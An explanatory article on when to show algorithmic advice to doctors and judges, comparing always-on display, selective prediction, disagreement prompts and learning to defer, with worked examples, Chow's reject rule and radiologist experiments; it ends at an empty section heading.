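# Showing algorithmic advice only when the model is uncertain or disagrees with the professional

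## Four ways to decide when advice appears

Professionals now get advice from statistical models on a wide range of judgments. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score for the risk that the defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Doctors see risk estimates for their patients, and child-protection staff see predictions of which children are in danger of abuse. In each case, the professional makes the final decision.

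Research on algorithmic advice has mostly examined how accurate the advice is and how to present it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked when it should appear, and observed that systems in use and earlier experiments gave it on every case. Consistent with this, *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles from 2013 to mid-2023, found 131 distinct sequences of interaction between a person and an AI. In 67 of them the AI's answer appeared with the case, and in 28 it followed the person's own first answer. Only nine allowed one party to hand the decision to the other.

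The ordinary design is an always-on display, which shows the professional the model's advice on every case. A conditional display is any design that shows the advice only on some cases, chosen by a rule.

### One doctor and one model

Suppose a hospital doctor reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, and a model gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means pneumonia is very likely. The hospital has four ways to decide when the doctor sees the model's advice.

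With an always-on display, the doctor sees the number for every X-ray and decides what to do with it. The number may appear next to the image from the start, or only after she has entered her own first reading.

The hospital can instead withhold the number where it is unlikely to help and leave the doctor to read those X-rays alone. The simplest rule hides predictions the model is unsure of. Computer scientists call this selective prediction and say that the model abstains on those cases. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 259 clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. The screen gave scores for some of three possible diagnoses and replaced unreliable scores with the words "the model defers to you", so a clinician can get partial advice on a single patient. In a more elaborate version by Noti and Chen, which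 they call an advising policy, the person enters an estimate, and a rule learned from data then determines whether the algorithm's estimate appears.

With a disagreement prompt, the doctor first reads the X-ray and records a finding, which the software then compares with the model's. An alert appears only if the two findings differ, and she can then reconsider. In breast-cancer screening this is called a safety net, and it is usually triggered only by mammograms that the model rates as suspicious with high confidence. A radiologist who suspects cancer where the model finds none therefore gets no prompt. Such alerts can be rare. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw them in 0.9% of examinations.

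Finally, the hospital can divide the X-rays between the model and the doctor. A rule sends some to the model, whose reading goes straight into the record, and the rest to the doctor, who never sees the model's share. That share is called the model's coverage. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which developers train the model together with the rule that decides which cases to pass on.

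The word "defer" causes some confusion because it is used in two ways. On the screen that Jabbour and colleagues built, it meant that the software had hidden its advice, and the clinician made the diagnosis whether or not advice appeared. In the framework of Madras and colleagues, the model's answer is final unless it defers, so a hospital that adopted such a system would not have a doctor deciding every case.

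Real products mix these designs. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system on records from the German screening programme. Mammograms that the model confidently classed as normal needed no radiologist. Low-confidence cases went to a radiologist without an AI classification. For mammograms the model confidently classed as suspicious, a safety net alerted the radiologist if they disagreed. The system therefore divided cases, withheld advice and prompted on disagreement. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, rather than modelling how they would react.

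### Two opposite uses of uncertainty

In the simplest sense, a model is uncertain when its number, *m*, is close to 0.5. One standard measure of this is *m*(1 − *m*), which peaks at 0.25 when *m* = 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when *m* = 0.95. Designers respond to high values in different ways, and two common choices are opposites.

*OA-MAP* (2026), a system that predicts how knee osteoarthritis will progress, uses uncertainty to attract attention. It raises a review flag whenever

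*U* > τ,

where *U* is the overall uncertainty score and τ a threshold fixed in advance. The flag asks a clinician to check the intermediate findings behind the prediction. If the clinician corrects one, the software recomputes the result. The uncertain case gets more on the screen than the others do.

Selective prediction does the reverse, withholding advice when the model is uncertain. The breast-screening software in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* works this way. It gives each examination one score for triage and one for the safety net. If neither score is decisive, it marks the examination "unclassified" and radiologists interpret it without a verdict from the model.

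A doctor can infer different things from an unflagged case, one with no alert and no advice, depending on the rule that decides when advice appears.

| Rule | What the absence of a flag or advice means |
|---|---|
| Flag uncertain predictions for review | The model's uncertainty is below the threshold |
| Withhold uncertain predictions | The model's uncertainty is above the threshold |
| Prompt only on disagreement | The model agrees with the doctor, or lacks the confidence to trigger a prompt |
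| Advising policy | The rule predicts that the advice would not improve this doctor's answer |

A doctor who moved from a hospital that flags uncertain predictions to one that hides them would have to reverse her reading of a blank screen, which would mean the model was confident at the first hospital and uncertain at the second. Dividing cases between the model and the doctor complicates this reading further. In the arrangement that Leibig and colleagues simulated, radiologists receive only the mammograms that the model did not confidently classify as normal, so they can rule out a confident normal even when the screen is blank.

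### What each rule needs as input

An always-on display needs no rule. Every conditional design does, and the rules differ a good deal in how much information they use.

The easiest input to use is the model's own confidence. Madras and colleagues describe a version with two cut-offs. The answer is no if the model's score is below the lower cut-off and yes if it is above the upper one, and the human decides anything in between. Developers can add the cut-offs to an existing model. But the model's confidence doesn't measure how well the human would do on the same case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that passes non-pigmented melanomas to a doctor because it is poor at recognising them. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

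A second input is the doctor's provisional answer, which both disagreement prompts and Noti and Chen's advising policy need. Their policy takes the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate, and predicts which estimate is closer to the truth. They trained it on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made about 500 defendants. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes a related approach called skeptical learning, in which a model learns alongside a person and queries the decisions it rates as doubtful. The doubt is about the person's answer, not the model's as in learning to defer. All three designs require the doctor to commit to a reading on every case before any advice can appear, including the many cases where none will.

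The doctor's likely error is the hardest input to estimate. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, showed that dividing cases well requires estimating, for each case, how often the algorithm would be wrong and how often a human would be wrong with a given amount of effort. For the algorithm, *m*(1 − *m*) is a rough first estimate. They found no comparably natural formula for human error, so they trained a separate model to predict it.

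Withholding advice well takes something different again. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing information on a case *x* as

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*),

where *r*₀ is the expected human error without the information and *r*₁ the expected human error with it. The software should show the advice only where the difference is positive and, if there is a limit on how often it may do so, only where the difference is largest. The model's accuracy does not appear in the formula at all. It matters only through what the person does with the advice.

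Suppose the doctor errs on 30% of a certain kind of X-ray and the model errs on 10%. A rule that divides cases between them would give these X-rays to the model. But if the doctor always ignores the model's advice, she still errs 30% of the time, so showing it has no value. For this reason, *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) includes the person's likelihood of accepting a recommendation in its rule for when to show advice.

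Estimating *r*₀ and *r*₁ is hard because nobody can judge the same case afresh both with and without advice. Giacchetta and colleagues use data in which at least two people judged each case, one with the information and one without. The resulting rule is for the average person in that group, and a particular doctor may be quite different.

### Automation bias, overruling and ownership

Three ideas about the human side recur in the arguments over these designs.

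Automation bias is following a machine's advice against evidence that should have led to another decision. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes an older, wider definition from Mosier and colleagues. It covers both commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both and adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

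Omission errors matter especially for conditional display because they occur when no alert appears. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured them in an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. When the software failed to raise an alert it should have, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software. Participants also made commission errors by acting on false alerts. A hospital that hides its model's worst advice reduces the opportunities for commission errors, but it also leaves more cases unflagged, which creates more opportunities for omission errors.

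A doctor overrules a model when she sees its advice and decides otherwise. Noti and Chen point out that people who work with an imperfect model are in effect expected to monitor it, and that much evidence shows they do this badly. With an always-on display, much of the advice confirms what the doctor already thought. A prompt that appears only when the model disagrees with her always requires her to overrule it or abandon her own reading. If the model handles a case alone, she has no advice to overrule.

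Decision ownership is the professional's sense that a decision was theirs to make and is theirs to answer for. Law and ethics also favor human responsibility. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) notes that an algorithm often may only recommend, even where it performs better, because humans must remain accountable for consequential choices. A professional's sense of ownership can change even when their formal authority does not. One participant in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". This is a single comment, and it could describe either a stronger or a weaker sense of responsibility.

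### An invented example

The figures below are made up. A doctor and a model each judge the same 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The doctor is right on 85% of them and the model on 90%. Their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong on a case the doctor gets wrong than on any other. Multiplying the rates gives the four cells of the table. For example, both are right on 0.85 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 765 cases.

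| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Doctor wrong | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the doctor and the model give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree on 780 cases and disagree on 220. None of the four arrangements can correct the 15 cases that both get wrong, and a disagreement prompt would not appear on them. So at most 985 decisions can be correct, compared with 850 for the doctor alone and 900 for the model alone.

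Any of the four arrangements could in principle get 985 cases right, but only if the doctor or a rule separates the 135 cases that only the model gets right from the 85 that only the doctor gets right. With an always-on display or a disagreement prompt, the doctor has to do this. If she accepts the model's answer in all 220 disagreements, she gets 900 cases right, the same as the model, and if she never accepts it, she stays at 850. If the hospital withholds advice or divides the cases, a rule has to separate them without access to the right answers.

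It is generous to assume that the doctor's and the model's errors are independent. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), citing earlier work by Steyvers and colleagues, reports that the best way to combine a human's judgments with a model's depends on how correlated their skills are. In the extreme case, all 100 of the model's errors fall among the doctor's 150. The doctor is then never right where the model is wrong, so the ceiling drops from 985 to 900 and no arrangement can beat the model alone.

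The table also assumes that the doctor's accuracy stays at 85% whatever the screen shows. Simulations of selective prediction usually do the same. As Jabbour and colleagues point out, they assume that a clinician who learns that the model has hidden its answer will judge the case exactly as she would have without a model.

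## The case for showing advice on every case

A theorem supports showing advice on every case. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a person who weighs evidence correctly can never expect to decide worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to decide better if there is any chance that the evidence will change her choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another forerunner from 1931.

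Suppose a doctor reads an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. Missing pneumonia does 2 units of harm, and treating a healthy patient does 1. Without the model she should not treat, because the expected harm is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if she doesn't and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if she does. Now suppose the model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, and she treats only when it flags. The expected harm is 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07 from needless treatment and 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.12 from missed cases, a total of 0.19. If the model flagged sick and healthy patients equally often, a flag would not change her 30% estimate, and the expected harm would stay at 0.6.

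The general proof takes one line. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the probability of seeing result *k* multiplied by the expected benefit of act *j* given that result. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*).

On the left, the doctor sees the result and then picks the best action for it, while on the right she picks one action in advance and keeps to it whatever the result. She could still choose that same action after seeing the advice, so the left side cannot be smaller. When a hospital hides a patient's score, she has to decide without it, as on the right.

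### Where the theorem stops

Skyrms lists what the proof assumes. Gathering the evidence must use no resources and must not change the facts. His counterexample is a film scene in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The person must also update her beliefs correctly, choose the best act afterwards, and be certain in advance that she will do both. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to information that makes something more probable but not certain.

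Most of these conditions seem to hold in a hospital, because a score takes little effort to read and doesn't change the patient's condition. But the theorem treats the advice as the last thing the doctor learns, and in practice she can go on to order tests or read old records. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, studied a perfect reasoner who receives advice and then decides how much more evidence to gather. In one example, a patient is low-risk with probability 0.3, severely ill with probability 0.1, or has a condition that makes treatment harmful with probability 0.6. Without advice, the doctor investigates before acting. Advice can shift her beliefs enough that further investigation no longer seems worth the effort, which saves her work but makes the final decision worse for the patient on average. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen with three or more possible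 states but never with two, so a yes-or-no diagnosis is not affected.

### What else hiding advice costs

Supporters of always showing advice also argue on practical grounds that a rule for hiding it makes a decision about the patient that the doctor never sees. Someone chose the threshold, or an algorithm learned it from data on other doctors, and a doctor who sees only a blank screen has no way to object to that choice.

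Doctors also learn where a model goes wrong by seeing its mistakes, and a hospital that hides unreliable scores removes many of those examples. The best field evidence on exposure is ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was right, or they may equally have got used to agreeing with it.

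Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even wrong advice can be useful. They object to experiments that record only whether a clinician accepts or rejects a recommendation. A mistaken diagnosis might still prompt a test or an early follow-up appointment that improves the outcome. Theirs is a position paper, and this possible benefit has to be weighed against the harm that Jabbour and colleagues measured when they showed clinicians wrong advice.

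Auditing is a weaker reason to show advice on every case than it seems. An always-on display gives an auditor the model's advice and the professional's decision for every case, all produced under the same conditions. But a conditional display can also leave a complete record if the software logs the advice it doesn't show. The always-on record also contains no decisions made without advice, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether the advice helps.

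### Showing the confidence instead of hiding the case

Anyone who accepts the theorem still has to deal with unreliable predictions. A system that shows advice on every case can display the model's confidence next to its advice, or show a probability instead of a verdict, and let the doctor decide how much weight to give the prediction.

A good reason to show advice on every case is that a score can be informative even when the model is most uncertain. Suppose that 15% of X-rays show pneumonia and that the scores are well calibrated, so pneumonia is present in half of the cases scored 0.5. Before anyone looks at an X-ray, the odds of pneumonia are 15 to 85. A score of 0.5 makes them even, multiplying them by 85/15, or about 5.7. Selective prediction would hide this score, which is substantial evidence for the doctor unless she has already learned the same thing from the X-ray.

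### What 227 radiologists did with the numbers

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professionals use a model's probabilities well. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and gave them past cases from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The experiment independently varied whether they also saw the model's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Each radiologist worked in all four conditions.

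The model was CheXpert, which its developers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays without clinical histories. Most participants saw each patient only once, but 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the model and then with it. These repeat assessments let the researchers compare the same person's judgment of the same patient with and without advice.

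Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they assigned to it exceeded 0.5. Accuracy here means agreement with this panel, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The model did better than 78% of the participants on this standard. The table gives the average effects for the two main findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality, with standard errors in brackets. Distances are between probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

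| | X-ray only | Effect of adding the model | Effect of adding the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the model's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 (0.003) | −0.001 (0.002) |
| Distance from the expert panel | 0.226 | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| Time per patient, in seconds | 154 | +5.9 (2.3) | +8.1 (2.5) |

Radiologists clearly moved towards the model, and on average this did nothing for their accuracy. The clinical history improved it by 4%.

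The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the model's probability for a finding brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's when that probability was below 0.2, but made them worse when it was between about 0.2 and 0.6. Advice also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

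The average effect of advice depends on the reference standard. Against the panel's average probability, without the cut at 0.5, the model's advice brought radiologists 0.006 closer. Against the pooled judgments of other participants who had read with the clinical history, it moved them 0.008 further away. The model's lead over radiologists is more sensitive to the choice of standard, since the model beat only 43% of them on the second one. None of these comparisons shows a large average benefit from advice.

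### Two errors in updating

For a perfect reasoner, advice should not have hurt in any range of scores. The mechanism that Chen and colleagues describe is a poor fit, since each finding is either present or absent and radiologists spent slightly longer on a case when they had advice. Agarwal and colleagues looked instead at how the radiologists combined the evidence, using the equation

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence in the model's score) + *d* × log(odds from own reading).

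The evidence in the score is the logarithm of the factor by which the score should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, though. If *d* = 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1, the radiologist adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the advice changes her decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too, so she doesn't use the advice fully, but it never leaves her worse off.

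The harm instead comes from the radiologists treating the score as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, multiplying the odds by 5.7 for a score of 0.5 is right for someone who has not seen the image. But a radiologist who has studied it and settled on 20% has already taken account of much of what produced the score. Given her reading, the score may add almost no evidence, or may even be evidence in the other direction. With the estimated weights, she would still go from 20% to about 32%.

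Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' unaided assessments by this error. In 22.5% of them, the naive update and the correct one pointed in opposite directions, and advice increased the distance from the panel by 0.042. In 25.1%, they pointed the same way and the naive update was no larger than the correct one, and advice reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the naive update was too large, and advice increased the distance by 0.032. The average of these effects, weighted by group share, is about +0.002, which matches the flat average.

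### Who should read which case

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the model, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the model's advice should decide a case, for each score the model might give. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, most of them without the model's advice. The researchers conclude that radiologists should "primarily work next to as opposed to with AI".

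The same calculation for perfect reasoners supports the theorem, since above $100 the share of cases that go to a radiologist with advice rises markedly. The case against always showing advice therefore depends on the updating errors, as Agarwal and colleagues say. They also calculated their policy from the experiment's data, and no participant used it. Participants without advice worked through a batch of cases in which nobody got any, rather than finding advice missing for one patient. Noti and Chen did test a selective rule on people, comparing them with a group that always received advice.

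### Can the errors be corrected?

If the problem is how people weigh advice, teaching them to weigh it better should make it worth showing on every case. A short briefing wasn't enough in Agarwal and colleagues' study, where participants read about the model's performance, studied its output on fifty example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. Offering a random subset a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The researchers leave longer training to future work.

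There is some sign of what training should teach. In the same experiment, 48% of radiologists did improve with advice, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. According to *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), radiologists gained more if they had a realistic idea of their own accuracy. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that teaching people their own error rates would help, but error rates are at least easier to teach than the inner workings of a model.

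Better confidence displays may not be enough. The radiologists already saw the model's confidence as a probability, and the uncertain probabilities were the ones that misled them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives another reason for doubt. It proves that any fixed rule for turning two or more parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party alone, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

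Suppose a doctor and a model each give a 60% probability to 100 cases, and each is calibrated, so 60 of each hundred are positive. If 40 cases are in both sets, all 40 could be negative, with the 60 positives in each set lying outside the overlap. Every case that both rate at 60% would then be negative. Nobody could tell this from the two probabilities alone. Someone has to know how the doctor's and the model's judgments are related, which the radiologists got wrong.

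Software could learn that from past cases and do the weighing itself. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that optimally combining the model's score with a radiologist's unaided reading would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A display built this way would show the combined probability on every case, after the radiologist had entered her own. They did not test such a display, and they warn that people may respond strategically. For example, a radiologist who knows that the software will discount her 70% could start entering 90%.

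## The case for dividing cases between model and professional

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made mistakes in combining the model's probability with their own reading. Dividing cases avoids this step, because either the model or the doctor decides each case alone. In principle, each case then goes to whichever is more likely to get it right, and doctors spend no time on cases that the model handles better.

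### Ten more correct decisions

Suppose the doctor and the model from the earlier invented example judge another 1,000 cases, and the doctor is again right on 85% of them and the model on 90%. This time the hospital can tell in advance which 600 cases are routine and which 400 are difficult.

| Correct decisions | 600 routine cases | 400 difficult cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 522 (87%) | 328 (82%) | 850 |
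| Model alone | 582 (97%) | 318 (79.5%) | 900 |
| Model takes routine cases, doctor takes difficult ones | 582 | 328 | 910 |

Compared with having a doctor read everything, dividing the cases gets 60 more right and saves the doctor 600 readings. This is a strong argument for a hospital where doctors still decide every case. Compared with using the model alone, dividing the cases gets only ten more right, and the doctor has to read 400 cases. At the $10 a reading that Agarwal and colleagues assumed, the hospital would pay $400 for each error it avoids.

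Those ten cases depend entirely on the doctor's 2.5-point lead on difficult cases. If her accuracy there falls from 82% to 79.5%, she gets 318 right, as many as the model, and the total drops back to 900. The 82% would normally come from records of doctors who read a full, mixed caseload, and they may not judge as well when they receive only the difficult cases.

Nobody checks the model's share, so its 18 errors on routine cases go uncorrected. If the model's and the doctor's errors are independent within each group, the doctor would have been right on about 16 of those 18 cases but wrong on about 76 of the 582 routine cases that the model got right. Dividing the cases therefore prevents about 76 possible mistakes but gives up about 16 possible corrections.

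### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for dividing cases takes no account of the doctor's ability. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best policy for a pattern-recognition machine that may decline to classify an item. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer. If it gives that answer, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and passing the case on cost *c*. The model should pass the case on when

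1 − *p* > *c*.

With *c* = 0.1, the model answers only when it is at least 90% sure. In the invented example, its chance of error is 3% on routine cases and 20.5% on difficult ones, so any *c* between those two figures produces the division in the table.

Chow also showed that a model's error rate can be calculated from the share of cases it sends to a professional at each cut-off. Suppose a hospital sends a doctor every case where the model's chance of error exceeds 20%. If it lowers the cut-off slightly, the next 100 cases sent to a doctor each have almost exactly a 20% chance of error, so the model makes about 20 fewer errors. Adding up such steps gives the whole trade-off between errors and cases sent to a doctor, without anyone needing to know the correct answer to any case.

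This only works if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. For example, a model that is overconfident when it labels an X-ray normal would need a stricter cut-off for normal than for pneumonia.

The hospital must also choose a value for *c*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that this is hard in some applications and discusses an alternative that Pietraszek proposed in 2005. Under this alternative, the hospital sets the highest error rate it will accept on the cases the model handles, then picks the rule with the greatest coverage that stays within that limit. A medical director may find it easier to set a limit of, say, 2% than to decide how much a doctor's attention is worth relative to a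 misdiagnosis.

### Adding the doctor's errors

Chow's *c* is the same for every case, which is reasonable if the doctor never errs or errs equally often on all cases. But if she is right on only 75% of the difficult cases, Chow's rule with *c* = 0.1 still sends them to her, and the total falls to 582 + 300 = 882, which is worse than the model alone.

Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the doctor's own loss on each case. Let *s* be 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it answers. With losses written as positive numbers, they train the model to minimise

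Σᵢ [(1 − *sᵢ*) × (model's loss on case *i*) + *sᵢ* × (doctor's loss on case *i* + γ)],

where γ is an optional fixed charge for using the doctor. If her loss is the same number α on every case, the last bracket becomes the constant α + γ, and the objective turns into the older one with *c* = α + γ. Madras and colleagues use this step to prove that learning to reject is a special case of learning to defer.

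Researchers tested learning to defer on real records but with simulated decision-makers. One dataset held about 11,000 records of criminal defendants, and the task was to predict reoffending. A second neural network, with information the model lacked, stood in for the judge. The researchers made this judge inconsistent by reversing 30% of its answers about people below the average age, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The software that had learned to defer sent the judge fewer of these younger defendants, an adjustment that a pair of cut-offs on the model's score can't make. At every rate of deferral, it was more accurate than software that had only learned to reject, and the best versions were more accurate than both the model and the simulated judge.

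### Training the model and the rule together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the theory on firmer ground. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer to case *x*, *m* the doctor's answer and *y* the truth, and let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the rule passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to minimise is the share of cases that the hospital as a whole gets wrong:

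*L*(*h*, *r*) = P(*r*(*x*) = 0 and *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + P(*r*(*x*) = 1 and *m* ≠ *y*).

For the division in the table, this is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.09, or 90 errors in 1,000 cases. The loss is lowest when the model always gives its most probable answer and the rule passes a case on whenever

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ maxₖ P(*y* = *k* | *x*).

The left side is the doctor's chance of being right on this kind of case, and the right side is the model's.

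A developer could estimate the two sides with separately trained models, as Raghu and colleagues did. Mozannar and Sontag object that a model trained alone wastes capacity on cases it will never decide. In their example, there are two groups of patients, and a simple model can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line. The doctor is perfect on the larger group, where no line can separate the sick from the healthy. A model trained on everyone learns a line that fits neither group, while one trained only on the smaller group can do well there and leave the rest to the doctor.

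In 200 simulated problems of this type, training the model and the rule together beat training them separately by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1). The set-up favoured joint training because the models were too simple for the whole task and the simulated expert was as good as possible on one group.

Training directly on *L* is impractical. It counts errors, and a tiny change to the model's internal weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the training algorithm can't tell which direction is an improvement. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother function, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "pass to the doctor" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total share of 1 among all the options, writing *q* for the share that each one gets, and its loss on a case is

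−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log *q*(pass),

where 1{*m* = *y*} equals 1 if the doctor was right and 0 if she was wrong. The first term falls as the model puts more weight on the true answer. The second falls as it puts more weight on passing, but it applies only to cases that the doctor got right.

A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss. Write *d* for the doctor's chance of being right on case *x*. Setting the derivatives of the average loss to zero gives the best shares:

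*q*(*k*) = P(*y* = *k* | *x*) / (1 + *d*) and *q*(pass) = *d* / (1 + *d*).

The denominators are the same, so "pass" gets the largest share exactly when the doctor's chance of being right exceeds the model's. For a difficult case with two possible answers in the invented example, the model's preferred answer gets 0.795/1.82 = 0.437, the other answer gets 0.113 and "pass" gets 0.451, so the case goes to the doctor.

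Consistency is a limited guarantee because its proof allows the model to be any function and uses the true probabilities, whereas a real network can represent only some functions and learns from a finite sample. Mozannar and Sontag therefore discuss a further property, which is that if some model and rule of the kind being trained could together make no errors, minimising the surrogate should find such a pair. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that Mozannar and Sontag's loss and several that extend it lack this property.

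That property isn't enough either. A loss in the style of Madras and colleagues has it but isn't consistent, and in Mozannar and Sontag's test on photographs it produced software that never deferred. During training, the model's loss shrank towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training never favoured passing a case to the expert.

The gains are smaller with human answers than in the simulated problems. Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs that fifty crowd workers had each labelled, and picked one worker's label at random for each photograph. These labels were right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the model handled 52% of the photographs and the combined accuracy was 96.3%. With separate training, the model handled 79% and the combined accuracy was 95.1%, no better than the workers alone. The workers had labelled the photographs before any rule divided them, so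 this was still a simulation.

Dividing cases can also be more unfair than leaving them all to either party. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive. The gap in false-positive rates was 0.23 for the model and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When each tweet went to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap rose to 0.45. Mozannar and Sontag's own method for dividing the tweets did not do significantly better.

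### When the queue is long or the expert is tired

The formulas so far treat the doctor as always available. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, studied a large language model that answers questions and can send some to a queue of human experts. They charge for wrong answers, for expert reviews and for time spent waiting. The best rule sends a question to the experts if

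model's accuracy < 1 − *M*/*cₑ*,

where *cₑ* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* is the cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the delay it causes for later ones. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100. When *M* is 10, the experts see every question on which the model's accuracy is below 90%. If the queue grows until *M* is 30, they see only those below 70%. The same question might get an expert's answer on a quiet morning and the model's on a busy afternoon.

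This is Chow's rule with a *c* that changes with the backlog. Saketos and colleagues also return to Chow's simplifying assumption that the experts are always right.

Their work also exposes a problem for any hospital that divides cases. The software gets feedback on the model's answer only when an expert reviews the question. If the model does well on its first few answers at some level of confidence, the software may stop sending such questions for review, and then it never gets the evidence that would correct an overestimate of the model's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate until it has enough reviews. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions, with a simulated queue.

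Doctors' accuracy also varies over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in a workshop. They correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This 11-point drop is much larger than the 2.5-point drop that removed the gain in the invented example, although it concerns only one kind of error.

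Mou and colleagues let an expert's chance of being right vary over time as well as from case to case. Their software tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and moves cases to the model when that record worsens. It was more accurate than software that ignored time in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but every expert was simulated. The software also needs feedback fairly quickly on whether the expert was right, and in cancer screening that feedback may take months or years. Mou and colleagues did test their software with late, wrong and missing feedback.

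New staff pose a similar difficulty, because the hospital has no record of their errors. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes software that adapts to a new expert after seeing a few of their past decisions. On a task with ten categories of picture, the smallest training set had only 20 labels per expert. These experts were also synthetic, and each was always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two. Real doctors' mistakes are probably harder to learn.

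### Dividing mammograms on stored records

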